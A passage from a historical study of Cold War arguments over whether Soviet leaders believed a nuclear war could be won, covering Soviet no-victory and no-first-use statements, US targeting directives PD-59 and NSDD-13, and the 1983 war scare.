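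Nathan Leites, who had spent decades studying Bolshevik writings, was similarly unsure whether Soviet leaders trusted their own ability to preempt. They would have to detect American preparations in time, agree on what they meant, and launch a nuclear attack based on a forecast. They might fire too late if they waited for certainty, or start an unintended war if they acted on weak evidence. An army can teach its officers to preempt while its political leaders hope never to rely on it. *Surprise And Preemption In Soviet Nuclear Strategy* (Skaggs, 1983), a study by a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, gave more weight to the war plans. It argued that Moscow wanted to prevent nuclear war but planned to use surprise and large numbers of weapons once one began.

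### Different questions, different answers

Leebaert's *Soviet military thinking* (1981) collected chapters by Ermarth, Sienkiewicz, Garthoff and Leites. The book would probably have frustrated a reader looking for a yes or no on whether Moscow thought nuclear war could be won.

| Author | Question mainly addressed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes | Would Soviet leaders fight for the best outcome, and would they strike first? | Yes, and they would preempt once they thought war unavoidable |
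| Douglass and Hoeber | Did they expect a victory worth having? | Yes, under certain conditions |
| Garthoff | Did they expect a victory worth having? | No, because they knew they could not escape retaliation |
| Ermarth | Did they expect a victory worth having? | Perhaps, if conditions favoured them, but they might also expect to lose |
| Sienkiewicz | Did they want war, and would they fight if it came? | They wished to avoid it but prepared to fight |
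| Lambeth | Would they fight for the best outcome? | Their doctrine said so, but the politicians would be cautious |
| Leites | Would they strike first? | They may have doubted that they could preempt successfully |

No one listed in the table thought that Soviet leaders wanted a nuclear war, or denied that the Soviet armed forces were preparing to fight one. Proof from Pipes that Soviet officers planned to destroy American missiles would not undermine Garthoff's argument. Garthoff could show that the officers recognised mutual deterrence, but they might still preempt if deterrence seemed about to fail, as Pipes claimed.

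Pipes and Garthoff disagreed about whether Soviet leaders expected the better-prepared side to come out of a war in tolerable condition. Garthoff's evidence bore on this question more directly, because it concerned whether an attack could succeed. Pipes relied more on inference, especially from Russian history and the scale of Soviet preparations.

The word "deterrence" caused confusion in English as well as in translation. Americans who read that Moscow "accepted deterrence" could think it had accepted vulnerability, and those who read that it "rejected deterrence" could think it was not trying to prevent war.

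In *The State of Western Research on Soviet Military Strategy and Policy*, Lambeth (1984) attributed the dispute mostly to what each side already assumed about the Soviet Union, and only partly to ambiguous evidence. He thought little more could be learned from the available Soviet writings. The experience with *Military Thought* supports him, since access to that secret source had not brought the two sides closer.

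### Did wartime losses make nuclear losses tolerable?

The argument from wartime losses was probably the most memorable part of Pipes's article. Pipes argued that Soviet leaders knew a state could survive the loss of tens of millions of people, because theirs had done so in the Second World War and emerged as a superpower. He concluded that they would regard similar losses in a nuclear war as bearable. He added that the country could lose 30 million people and be no worse off, in casualties, than it was in 1945.

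The first step is sound. *Losses Suffered by the Population of the USSR 1918-1958* compares the actual population with the number expected from normal births and deaths, and attributes a shortfall of 27.4 million to 1939–45. Its figures for the worst periods between 1914 and 1945 add up to 51.3 million, not far below Pipes's 60 million.

The comparison with nuclear war is harder to sustain. The Soviet population was about 195 million in 1941 and 265 million in 1980. Using these totals and the American intelligence estimate of March 1980, one can compare the shares:

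| Case | Dead | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–45 | 27.4 million | 14 percent |
| Nuclear war, little or no preparation | 85 million | 32 percent |
| Nuclear war, city shelters full | 60 million | 23 percent |
| Nuclear war, shelters full and cities evacuated | 15 million | 6 percent |

The nuclear figures leave out later deaths from hunger, disease and untreated injuries, while the wartime figure includes such deaths. Even so, only the last case is milder than the Second World War, and it depends on several days' warning and a successful evacuation. In the first case, the share of the population killed is more than twice the wartime share. In 1965 McNamara had thought that deterrence required threatening to kill a quarter to a third of the population. The wartime losses were well below that, so surviving them did not show that the country could survive what American planners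 were threatening.

A nuclear war would also have been faster. The Soviet Union had almost four years, from June 1941 to May 1945, to move factories east, train new armies and receive supplies from its allies. In a nuclear war, much of the killing would have happened within hours, and the survivors would have had no untouched industrial region. According to the 1980 essay, recovery depended on the government and the army surviving, but American missiles could be aimed at both.

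The third step has a deeper problem, which is that Soviet leaders did not choose to lose 27 million people in exchange for victory. Germany invaded, and the alternative to fighting on was conquest. People who have endured something terrible would not necessarily accept it again, and may well fear it more. Ermarth wrote that the human side of a nuclear catastrophe might be more real to Russians than to Americans, for whom it was vague.

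*Reason*'s review offered a harsher version of the argument, which avoids part of this objection. It said that the members of the Politburo had all served under Stalin, when the regime treated the killing of 20 million citizens as an administrative necessity. Such men might not care much about casualties. But Stalin's killings left the Soviet state intact and its rulers in command, while a nuclear war might destroy both the state and its rulers. A leader indifferent to other people's deaths could still be very frightened of losing his army, his capital and his own life.

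The argument remains useful only as a warning about "unacceptable damage". Americans had chosen the threshold themselves, and the 1980 essay's question about whose norms they had used was justified. Soviet history is a reason to think that Moscow would keep fighting after losses that might make another government surrender, but it is only weak evidence that Moscow thought such losses worth risking.

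### Did preparations show a belief in victory?

The other argument is that Soviet leaders must have thought they could win, since they built shelters and counterforce missiles and drew up war plans, and governments don't spend huge sums preparing for something they think is hopeless.

Pipes was right that Soviet leaders did not share the view, common among American strategists, that trying to limit damage was futile or harmful. They built shelters for workers, which would have been a waste of money if they had been certain that nothing could reduce their losses.

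But a government can try to limit its losses in a nuclear war without expecting to gain from one. Asked in 1986 what he inferred from the Soviet emphasis on defence, Pipes said that Soviet leaders rejected mutual assured destruction and believed that "if war breaks out you have to fight it". A government could hold both of those views and still dread nuclear war.

Writers at the time offered several other explanations. Lambeth wrote that Soviet planners prepared to fight because they thought this was the best way to deter. In Strode's account, superiority brought diplomatic advantages in peacetime. The sceptics Lambeth described attributed much of the arsenal to institutional momentum. The British analyst Peter Vigor also warned that a military buildup did not prove that doctrine had driven it.

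American practice is another reason for caution. Ermarth noted that although Washington was restrained about building silo-destroying weapons, the officers in charge of the existing ones might have to give Soviet silos a high priority simply because their job required it. A Soviet analyst who saw only the target list could have concluded that Washington expected to win.

Distinguishing a government that believed in victory from one that was frightened but careful would require evidence that would differ between the two. The most useful would be calculations of what would survive American retaliation, along with signs of how the leaders reacted to them. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study concluded that Moscow could not win even by striking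 first. Soviet preparations for nuclear war continued after the study.

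## Soviet statements that nuclear war could not be won and their Western reception, 1977 to 1985

Between 1977 and 1985, while American analysts argued over military manuals, Soviet leaders publicly rejected seeking superiority, expecting victory in a nuclear war, and using nuclear weapons first. These statements differed in content and audience, though people often treat them as a single message. The country's senior officer did not at first accept all of them.

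| Date | Speaker | Audience | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 1977 | Brezhnev | Veterans, workers and soldiers in Tula, and Soviet television viewers | The Soviet Union does not seek superiority in order to strike first |
| Early 1977 | Ustinov, defence minister | Readers of the Party journal *Kommunist* | The Soviet Union does not seek superiority |
| 1979 | Ogarkov, Chief of the General Staff | Readers of the *Soviet Military Encyclopedia* | Socialist states have objective possibilities of winning a nuclear war |
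| 23 February 1981 | Brezhnev | Twenty-sixth Party Congress | Expecting to win a nuclear war is madness |
| 21 October 1981 | Brezhnev | Readers of *Pravda* | Starting one in the hope of winning is suicide |
| 2 November 1981 | Brezhnev | Readers of *Der Spiegel*, a West German magazine | No nuclear war would stay limited |
| 15 June 1982 | Brezhnev | United Nations | The Soviet Union will not use nuclear weapons first |
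| 12 July 1982 | Ustinov | Readers of *Pravda* | The armed forces will train and control their weapons accordingly |
| 9 May 1984 | Ogarkov | Readers of *Red Star*, the army newspaper | No first strike can prevent a crushing reply |
| 21 November 1985 | Gorbachev, jointly with Reagan | Everyone | A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought |

None of these speakers denied that Soviet forces would fight for the best outcome they could get if war came.

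### Superiority disowned at Tula

Brezhnev went to Tula, an arms-making city south of Moscow, to present a medal for its defence against the Germans in 1941. *Brezhnev Speech* (Brezhnev, 1977), the English text released by the Soviet news agency, is mostly about harvests, wages and housing. In the part on foreign policy, he called it absurd to claim that the Soviet Union was arming beyond the needs of defence, or seeking superiority "with the aim of delivering the first strike". He said Soviet policy was to avoid the first strike, the second strike and nuclear war in general.

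Brezhnev did not say whether a nuclear war could be won. A suspicious reader might also have noticed that his denial of seeking superiority covered only one particular purpose. In January 1979, in Time's *An Interview with Brezhnev*, he said more plainly that the Soviet Union was not seeking military superiority over the West and did not need it.

At Tula, Brezhnev also complained that Western intelligence agencies and institutes were producing thick reports that misrepresented Soviet defence measures. He named no one, but he may have been thinking of Team B, whose work the New York Times had described three weeks earlier.

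Brezhnev gave the speech two days before Jimmy Carter took office, and he made sure that Carter knew his position. In a letter that the Soviet ambassador delivered on 4 February, now in a digital archive at the University of Maryland (1977), Brezhnev welcomed Carter's wish for better relations. He wrote that it matched the approach he had "expressed again in public not long ago", very probably a reference to Tula. He also asked Washington to begin by completing the arms agreement outlined at Vladivostok in 1974, but in March Carter proposed much deeper cuts instead. Even after the speech, Carter's officials were not sure what Moscow believed. In August 1980 Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said that at least some Soviet circles seemed to take the theoretical possibility of victory seriously.

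The West German government was more willing to use the Tula formula. In May 1978 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and Brezhnev signed a joint declaration that nobody should seek military superiority and that rough parity was enough for defence. The declaration did not commit Bonn to anything it disliked, and Schmidt could cite Brezhnev's agreement to it when the two governments disagreed about whose missiles were upsetting the balance in Europe.

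The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), which monitored and translated foreign media for the US government, studied these speeches more closely than any other American intelligence agency. In May 1979 it published a study of Brezhnev's changing security policy. The Christian Science Monitor described the study as perhaps the only publication to begin with what the political leaders said rather than with military doctrine. The newspaper also reported the hawks' answer that the leaders' denials were camouflage and the military manuals revealed their real intentions.

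### "Dangerous madness"

Brezhnev told the Party Congress in February 1981 that trying to get ahead in the arms race or expecting to win a nuclear war "is dangerous madness", according to the English edition of his speeches at the Marxists Internet Archive. He had just argued that the two sides' forces were roughly equal, conceding that the Soviet Union had more tanks but claiming that NATO had more anti-tank weapons. Twenty years earlier, Marshal Malinovsky had told another Party Congress that he was deeply convinced the socialist camp would win.

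American officials hardly noticed Brezhnev's sentence about victory. A White House file, the Reagan Library's *Party Congress 26th, 27th*, holds three American readings of the speech from the following three days. FBIS quoted the sentence and treated it as part of a familiar argument for arms control. Alexander Haig, Reagan's Secretary of State, cabled the American mission at NATO that the speech was a clear effort to divide the alliance. He took Brezhnev's warning that a "limited" nuclear war would destroy European civilisation as an attempt at intimidation. His six-page cable does not mention the sentence about victory.

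Richard Pipes, who had joined the National Security Council staff, gave the third reading. He told Reagan's National Security Advisor that the Congress so far was "as dull as had been expected" and that the foreign policy part of the speech seemed to have been drafted with America's European allies in mind. He also pointed out that Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, had given a very belligerent address two days before. Like the first two readings, his did not mention the sentence in the speech that directly contradicted the title of his best-known article.

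This is hard to reconcile with Team B's rule that Communist rulers had to mean what they told their own people, because officials took it as orders. That rule applied to a leader's report to a Party Congress as clearly as to any public speech. Officials did treat the report as guidance. A month later the head of the KGB lectured the service's Party members on the tasks that followed from it (Andropov, 1981, *The Results of 26th Congress of the CPSU*). Pipes could fairly have replied that foreigners were listening to the Congress as well. But the panel's rule didn't cover statements meant for both audiences, as most of the important Soviet statements were.

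Time's *Brezhnev proposes an "active dialogue" with the U.S* reported that some American analysts saw Brezhnev's speech as an attempt to head off an expensive arms race. One of them, S. Frederick Starr, thought Brezhnev had heard Reagan's plans for the military budget and knew that matching them would be painful. If so, Brezhnev had a self-interested reason to want an agreement, which would make his offer more credible but would not show what he thought a nuclear war would be like.

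In October 1981 Reagan said that the Soviet leaders, judging by what they said among themselves, thought a nuclear war could be won. A journalist from *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, asked Brezhnev, the Party leader, about this. The paper published his answer, and the Soviet mission had the exchange circulated at the United Nations (in Spanish, *Contestacion del Señor L.I. Breznev* (1981)). Brezhnev repeated the remark about madness and added that only someone who had decided on suicide would start a nuclear war hoping to win it. He said retaliation would follow however the attacker began. General Talensky had written much the same in 1960, when his was a minority view, and the Soviet delegation had said it to American negotiators in 1969.

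The interview with *Der Spiegel* appeared twelve days later, shortly before Brezhnev was due to visit Bonn. He said that a nuclear war in Europe would inevitably spread to the rest of the world, and that Soviet doctrine ruled out preventive war and the "first strike" concept. Papers Past's *'No limited N-war'*, a newspaper report of the interview, linked it to another remark of Reagan's, that the two sides might exchange tactical nuclear weapons without the war escalating. Brezhnev also promised never to use nuclear weapons against a country that did not make or acquire them and had none on its soil. The promise did not cover West Germany unless it had the American nuclear weapons on its soil removed.

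### The pledge of June 1982

The message that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read to the UN General Assembly on 15 June 1982 went further, because it contained an obligation. In *Message from L.I. Brezhnev*, Brezhnev (1982) announced that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons, effective immediately. His stated reason was that a nuclear war could destroy human civilisation and perhaps end life on earth. In 1955 the Party had condemned Georgy Malenkov for saying that a world war would destroy civilisation, an argument that was now the stated basis of Soviet policy.

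Moscow had previously wanted a mutual agreement. At Tula, Brezhnev had complained that when the Warsaw Pact proposed one, NATO replied that it had to keep the possibility of threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. In 1982 he acted unilaterally, but said that the other nuclear powers ought to follow and that the Soviet Union would naturally take their behavior into account.

Taken literally, the pledge ruled out both a surprise first strike and preemption, since in each case the Soviet Union would launch first. It arguably allowed launch under attack, because the enemy would already have fired. But inspectors could not verify the pledge in peacetime, and a leader convinced that American missiles were minutes from launch could have broken it at once by ordering a strike.

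Moscow also gave up less by making this pledge than NATO would have by making a similar one. The alliance thought it might lose a conventional war in Europe, and relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to prevent one. In April 1982, as four former senior American officials were urging NATO to consider giving up that threat, Haig argued that a no-first-use pledge would leave the West with nothing to balance Soviet conventional strength. West European governments mostly agreed, since a conventional war would be fought on their territory. Five days before Gromyko spoke, NATO's leaders, meeting in Bonn, promised never to use any of their weapons except in response to attack. That promise applied to both conventional and nuclear weapons, but still allowed NATO to respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

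Western governments had a good reason not to make the same pledge, but it was not a reason to think the Soviet pledge was false. A country with larger armies does better if nobody uses nuclear weapons, so its leaders can sincerely promise not to use them first. A Time article about the suspicions that Soviet strategy still aroused recorded the promise, along with Brezhnev's talk of madness, as the "public and official" Soviet answer.

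### What the marshals said

Dmitri Ustinov held the rank of marshal but had spent his career running the arms industry. The Christian Science Monitor reported that he and the commander of the Warsaw Pact's forces both repeated the renunciation of superiority soon after Tula. It also reported that military spokesmen who had resisted the new line now described parity as a reality of recent years.

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became Chief of the General Staff in 1977, was slower to change his position. In his 1979 article on strategy in the *Soviet Military Encyclopedia*, he wrote that the socialist states would have certain advantages in a nuclear war because of their just cause and superior social system, and that these advantages created objective possibilities of victory. This was two years after the Tula speech, and anyone who thought the politicians were insincere could cite it. The article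 repeated the old formula from Sokolovsky's textbook, basing victory on history and justice without estimating the dead. In an article of 1981 and a booklet of 1982, Ogarkov wrote mainly about readiness for war. By May 1984 he was telling *Red Star* that both sides had so many nuclear weapons, of so many kinds, that neither could destroy the other's in one strike, and that even the few that survived could deliver a crushing reply.

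That argument is about how weapons perform, and it is the basis of assured destruction. Doctrine did not require an officer to make it, so it is stronger evidence than another declaration that war would be terrible.

Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* in July 1982 that, as a consequence of the no-first-use pledge, troops and staffs would focus more in training on keeping a conventional conflict from becoming nuclear, and that controls against unauthorised launch would be stricter. Western intelligence could partly check this claim because it watched Soviet exercises.

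Few Western specialists seem to have changed their minds. In a 1985 study drawing on two decades of Soviet military dictionaries, textbooks and journals, McConnell wrote that it was widely believed in the West that Soviet doctrine had changed little since the early 1960s and still centred on winning an all-out nuclear war. He argued that the doctrine had shifted.

### Reagan's sentence

Reagan spoke the best-known sentence of the period in a radio address on 17 April 1982, fourteen months after Brezhnev's remark about madness (Reagan Library 1982). He said that everyone who had governed America in the nuclear age had had to recognise that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He did not mention that Brezhnev had also ruled out winning. He told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you", but rejected the freeze on nuclear arsenals that most of them wanted, because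 he thought it would preserve a Soviet lead.

The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) dates Reagan's first statement that nuclear war cannot be won to his speech to the Japanese parliament in November 1983, but he had already said it in his radio address of April 1982. In Tokyo he said "can never be won". He returned to "cannot be won" in the State of the Union address of January 1984, although the Council for a Livable World's *Reagan on Nuclear War* quotes that address with the Tokyo wording. On 9 November 1985, shortly before meeting Gorbachev, Reagan told American and foreign listeners that he had said many times, and would say again, that nuclear war could not be won. According to the Center for History and New Media, the Soviet authorities neither broadcast nor jammed that address.

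The sentence appeared when the White House was worried about public opinion. According to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*, the administration set up an interdepartmental group in the spring of 1982 to counter the campaign for a nuclear freeze and regain control of the debate. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner treats the April address as part of a dramatic change in the administration's rhetoric under pressure from protesters at home and, even more, in Western Europe.

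In their joint statement at Geneva on 21 November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Reagan had been saying this for three and a half years, so his administration could hardly call it Soviet propaganda. The statement also said that neither side would seek military superiority, as Brezhnev had been saying since his 1977 speech at Tula. The United States did not have to change its policy, because NATO kept its option to use nuclear weapons first. Presidents Biden and Putin reaffirmed the sentence about nuclear war in June 2021, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes.

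### The case for propaganda

Those who read the Soviet statements as propaganda pointed mainly to their timing. In December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 American cruise and Pershing missiles in Western Europe, and stopping them became Moscow's most urgent aim there. The speech that called victory madness also proposed a moratorium on new medium-range missiles in Europe. Haig objected that this would freeze a Soviet advantage, since the Soviet Union had already deployed many SS-20s. Brezhnev spoke to *Der Spiegel* during a wave of demonstrations against the American missiles. The pledge to the United Nations came three days after a huge rally for disarmament in New York.

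In *The Peace Movement and the USSR* (1982), an essay for *Commentary*, the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky called the "struggle for peace" a cornerstone of Soviet foreign policy from the beginning. He argued that the Bolsheviks had come to power promising peace and had understood early how powerful a weapon people's longing for it could be.

The statements were also conveniently aimed at American doctrine. In *Cold war or détente?*, Georgi Arbatov, who directed Moscow's institute for the study of the United States, told Western readers that American counterforce doctrine and talk of "surgical" strikes were attempts to make war thinkable, and he warned of nuclear suicide. But Soviet officers had written for twenty years about destroying enemy missiles, and the large Soviet ICBMs were well suited to that purpose.

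Finally, Soviet forces did not visibly change. SS-20s continued to enter service throughout these years, and the Soviet Union gave up no weapons because of the Tula speech or the no-first-use pledge. Hawks reasonably questioned the value of a promise that had no visible effect on the military.

### The case for policy

Those who took the statements seriously pointed first to their Soviet audiences. Brezhnev renounced superiority on national television, in front of arms workers, veterans and soldiers, and he told the assembled Party that it was madness to expect victory. If he had wanted only to reassure West Germans, he could have done so without telling Soviet officers that their manuals were wrong. Ustinov, and eventually Ogarkov, gave military readers the same message.

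Timing is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. It can explain why Brezhnev said something in a particular month, and to whom, but politicians choose useful moments for true statements as well as false ones. A Soviet analyst could have noted that Reagan first said a nuclear war could not be won just as the freeze movement was growing, that he directed the remark at protesters, and that he asked for more nuclear weapons in the same address. By the tests that Haig and Pipes applied to Brezhnev, Reagan was also making propaganda. In a sense both men were, but that doesn't show that either of them thought a nuclear war could be won.

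The argument from Soviet forces is better, but it assumes that a government which had given up on victory would have bought visibly fewer weapons or different ones. It might not have, because it would still have wanted to be able to retaliate, and Brezhnev, while disowning superiority, had said he would let nobody else gain it. The pace of buying was a better clue, and the flat spending on new weapons after 1976 favoured the doves, though they did not have the figures at the time. The slowdown began before the Tula speech, so the speech didn't cause it, but a leadership that was secretly racing for superiority would probably have kept increasing its spending.

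### What could have told the two apart

More statements to foreigners would not have helped show whether Soviet leaders were sincere, because they would have made such statements either way. Useful evidence had to be something that a government only pretending to hold this view would probably not have produced.

One kind of evidence about Brezhnev's sincerity was material that outsiders were not supposed to see. If his statements were only for show, lectures to Party members in the armed forces and articles in the restricted journal *Military Thought* should have told officers to ignore them. If they were policy, the lectures and articles should have explained them, and officers should have complained. The Christian Science Monitor reported such complaints in the years up to 1977, which is probably the best public evidence of sincerity at the time. American agencies did obtain *Military Thought*,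 though often late.

Military exercises were another test of the no-first-use pledge. A staff that took the pledge seriously would have to practise losing ground in a conventional battle without resorting to nuclear weapons, and practise surviving an enemy's first strike, while one that considered it just for show would keep rehearsing its own first strike. Ustinov had in effect invited this comparison. The test was imperfect because armies rehearse many things they don't intend to do, but a lasting change in the pattern of exercises after 1982 would have been hard to fake.

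Neither test could have shown what the Politburo thought would be left after a war. Western governments had no direct evidence of that, so they judged the statements by what they already believed about the speaker.

### How the words were drafted and what they changed

*The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev 1981*, kept by a senior official in the Central Committee's International Department, shows how such texts were produced. Brezhnev's aides drafted the 1981 Congress report at Zavidovo, a government hunting estate outside Moscow, and Brezhnev sent it to the other Politburo members and Party secretaries for comment. According to Chernyaev, they sent praise as well as comments. His chief, Boris Ponomarev, asked him whether it would be appropriate to call the report worthy of the great Party. Chernyaev had to help Ponomarev find lofty phrases for the report, though Chernyaev had not read it.

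So the sentence about madness was deliberate. Ustinov and the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, both sat on the Politburo and had the chance to object. But Soviet leaders were expected to respond to a draft with a letter of praise, so their silence is poor evidence that they agreed with every line.

Historians know less about who wrote the Tula formula. Brezhnev said in the televised speech that he was repeating an assurance he had recently given to American businessmen, which gives some support to those who thought it was meant for Washington. McConnell suspected a connection with domestic planning. He thought it conceivable that the formula was part of the background to a twenty-year programme up to 2000. If so, it was a decision about the future size and purpose of the armed forces as well as a message to Carter.

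The statements' effect on military planning is also uncertain. The National Security Archive holds the record of a 1990 interview with a General Staff officer who directed the writing of a top-secret, three-volume manual on strategy. His team wrote and revised it between 1977 and 1986, and it became the basic reference for Soviet nuclear and conventional planning. The General Staff therefore kept refining its plans for nuclear war from the year of the Tula speech until after the Geneva summit. This does not prove bad faith, because a country that intends only to retaliate also needs plans, and the General Staff had concluded by 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic.

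Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who succeeded Ogarkov, later told American researchers that the Soviet Union had never intended to use nuclear weapons first, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents. If he was right, the 1982 pledge only announced an existing intention. "Never" is probably too strong, because Hines had learned that Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, preferred to rely on striking first, and Akhromeev himself allowed that preemption would in theory have brought an advantage. The pledge could still have mattered to the officers below him, since Soviet textbooks had treated firing first as a respectable option, and a commander who planned to do so after June 1982 was planning to break his country's word.

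## Effects on American policy and the war scare of 1983

The belief that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war had a clearer influence on American war plans than on American weapons. Presidents Carter and Reagan both changed what the United States would aim at in a nuclear war, and their officials justified the changes partly by citing what they thought Soviet leaders believed. Meanwhile, American plans, missiles and exercises alarmed Soviet leaders, and by 1983 some of them feared an American first strike.

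### The Committee on the Present Danger

In November 1976, days after Jimmy Carter's election, a group of former officials, scholars and businessmen launched the Committee on the Present Danger to warn that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. Paul Nitze, then an adviser to Team B, helped found the committee, and Richard Pipes was also a member. The committee campaigned against the SALT II treaty.

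Its most effective argument was that American missile silos were vulnerable. Nitze reasoned that the Soviet Union might use part of its ICBM force to destroy most American ICBMs on the ground. The president would still have missile submarines, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy the remaining Soviet silos and were useful mainly against cities. If he attacked Soviet cities, the Soviet Union would destroy American cities in return, so he might give in instead.

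People called this danger the "window of vulnerability". It depended on very accurate Soviet missiles, and the intelligence agencies later decided they had overestimated the accuracy. It also required a Soviet leader to risk his country on the assumption that an American president would not retaliate after an attack that had killed millions of Americans. People who already thought Soviet leaders expected to win found this much easier to imagine.

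The effect on weapons is hard to isolate. In 1979 Carter approved the M-X missile and planned to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters, so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters to hit. Reagan dropped the shelters, and in 1983 a commission he had appointed recommended putting the M-X in existing silos. The United States eventually deployed 50 there. Using those silos would have made little sense if the main purpose of the M-X had been to avoid basing missiles in vulnerable silos. The wish to threaten Soviet silos probably mattered at least as much.

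Reagan had joined the committee's board in 1979, and more than 30 of its members took posts in his administration. Team B members also served in it. Pipes was at the National Security Council, Paul Wolfowitz ran the State Department's policy planning staff, and Nitze led the negotiations on medium-range missiles in Europe. They did not all favor the same policies. In 1982 Nitze and his Soviet counterpart worked out a compromise under which the United States would have given up its new Pershing II missile, but both governments rejected it.

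### Carter's directive

Carter's review of nuclear targeting began with a complaint from Zbigniew Brzezinski, his National Security Advisor, who told him in March 1977 that most of the options in the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war, called for massive strikes. A president facing a limited attack would have had few smaller options. Richard Nixon had signed a directive in 1974 to fix the same problem.

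Soviet beliefs became part of the argument in November 1978, when Leon Sloss, a former State Department official, completed a study for Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), the study found that Moscow had a "concept of victory, even in nuclear war", which meant having forces that could dominate the post-war world. The study concluded that the United States should reduce Soviet hopes of military success by threatening Soviet forces, command posts and the installations that supported them. If Soviet leaders could tolerate losing cities, as Pipes had argued, Washington had to threaten the army, weapons and control of the country that they valued more.

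Officials disagreed about whether Soviet leaders valued this most. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, agreed that the threat to the Soviet population deterred Moscow most. Brown disagreed and put more weight on military and leadership targets.

Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, or PD-59, on 25 July 1980. The directive, published in the State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, aimed to ensure that an adversary considering aggression would see no outcome as a victory "on any plausible definition". It allowed the president to direct most of a first response at military and control targets, including armies on the move. Planners also had to prepare attacks on the political control system and on general industry, which the president could order at once or hold back for a long time. A large reserve force would survive for later use.

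The directive required planners to give the president the option of launching on warning of an attack, especially for vulnerable ICBMs, though it did not make doing so American policy. Two White House aides, William Odom and former Team B adviser Jasper Welch, objected that this was very dangerous, but Brown insisted on it.

A member of Team B, evidently Pipes, later told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that Brzezinski's panel had reached conclusions very similar to Team B's and that Carter had issued PD-59 on that basis. This is partly right, since the Sloss study did reach a similar conclusion about Soviet doctrine and its findings shaped the choice of targets. But the White House had wanted smaller and more flexible options before the study began. An election was also approaching. The day before Carter signed, Odom pointed out to Brzezinski that the Republican platform contained a good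 deal of "nuclear war-fighting doctrine", and said the directive would clarify the administration's own policy.

The change in targeting was also smaller than it sounded. American plans had always given priority to military targets, and Brown had already explained the new "countervailing strategy" in his January 1979 annual report, according to a White House memorandum held by the National Security Archive. Brown publicly called the strategy an evolution, while Brzezinski privately called it fundamentally different and wanted credit for it.

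Edmund Muskie, who had replaced Vance as Secretary of State, learned of the directive from newspapers in August. His adviser on Soviet affairs, Marshall Shulman, wrote to him in September that Washington might be giving Soviet military literature more weight than it deserved. He pointed out that Soviet readers of American military writing could easily conclude that the United States believed in winning too. He added that even if Moscow did have a concept of victory, imitating it might make things worse, and that talk of targeting Soviet leaders and their communications would make those leaders feel more vulnerable.

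### Reagan's guidance on prevailing

In October 1981, Reagan replaced PD-59 with *National Security Decision Directive Number 13*, which kept most of Carter's target categories but set a more ambitious goal. If a nuclear attack came, the United States and its allies "must prevail". American forces had to be able to fight a nuclear war "of indefinite duration" and force Moscow to end it on terms favourable to the United States. The Soviet political and military leadership ranked second among the targets, after nuclear forces. Planners had to be able to withhold attacks on the leaders and the economy, so that Moscow would still have a government capable of stopping the war and something to lose.

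Team B's rules for reading Soviet texts would make this directive strong evidence that Washington believed it could win a nuclear war, because it was secret, binding on officials and accompanied by large weapons programmes. But its first stated objective was to deter an attack, and six months later Reagan said publicly that a nuclear war could not be won. The directive shows that his administration meant to fight for the best outcome it could get, but not that he expected that outcome to be worth having.

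The Pentagon's planning continued regardless of what Reagan said in public. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* reports that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger signed a 125-page guidance document embracing protracted nuclear war in March 1982, and that Reagan endorsed it in May, a month after his radio address. Odom thought Reagan's directive followed PD-59 but with less understanding, and he later wrote that officials had done little or nothing of consequence to carry out the change.

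### Operation RYAN

Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor as Soviet leader, told a meeting of Warsaw Pact leaders in January 1983 that the Americans were talking about surviving and winning a protracted nuclear war. He said it was hard to tell blackmail from "a genuine readiness to take the final step".

Andropov's worry predated Reagan's directive. In two secret speeches in March and May 1981, while he was still head of the KGB, he told its officers that they must not miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. Brezhnev attended the second speech. The National Security Archive (2018) published both texts from the Ukrainian KGB archive. They support much of what Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, had said about the resulting intelligence effort, Operation RYAN. The name came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

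In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations a list of 20 tasks. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would go in a war, and to watch shelters, military communications, blood bank stocks and church leaders. They had to report on some of these subjects at least every two weeks. They would always have something to report, since governments build shelters and collect blood in peacetime too. The KGB also had a computer model with 40,000 weighted factors, which by 1984 rated Soviet power at only 45 percent of American power, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015).

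Andropov may not have expected an attack soon. In 1981 he told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted superiority so that it could put the Soviet Union in "check" and then declare "checkmate" without fighting. He added, "Maybe I am wrong." Rebecca Strode had described Soviet aims in almost the same way the year before. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was probably the only general secretary he served under who believed an attack could come at any moment.

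The Pershing II, due to arrive in West Germany at the end of 1983, made these fears worse. The United States gave its range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists estimated 2,500, which was enough. In October Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the missile was meant for a "decapitation strike". As far as anyone knows, he was wrong about American intentions, but newspapers had reported in 1980 that American plans gave priority to leadership targets. Shulman's warning had been a good one, because a policy meant to deter leaders who supposedly expected to win gave them another reason to fear that Washington would strike first.

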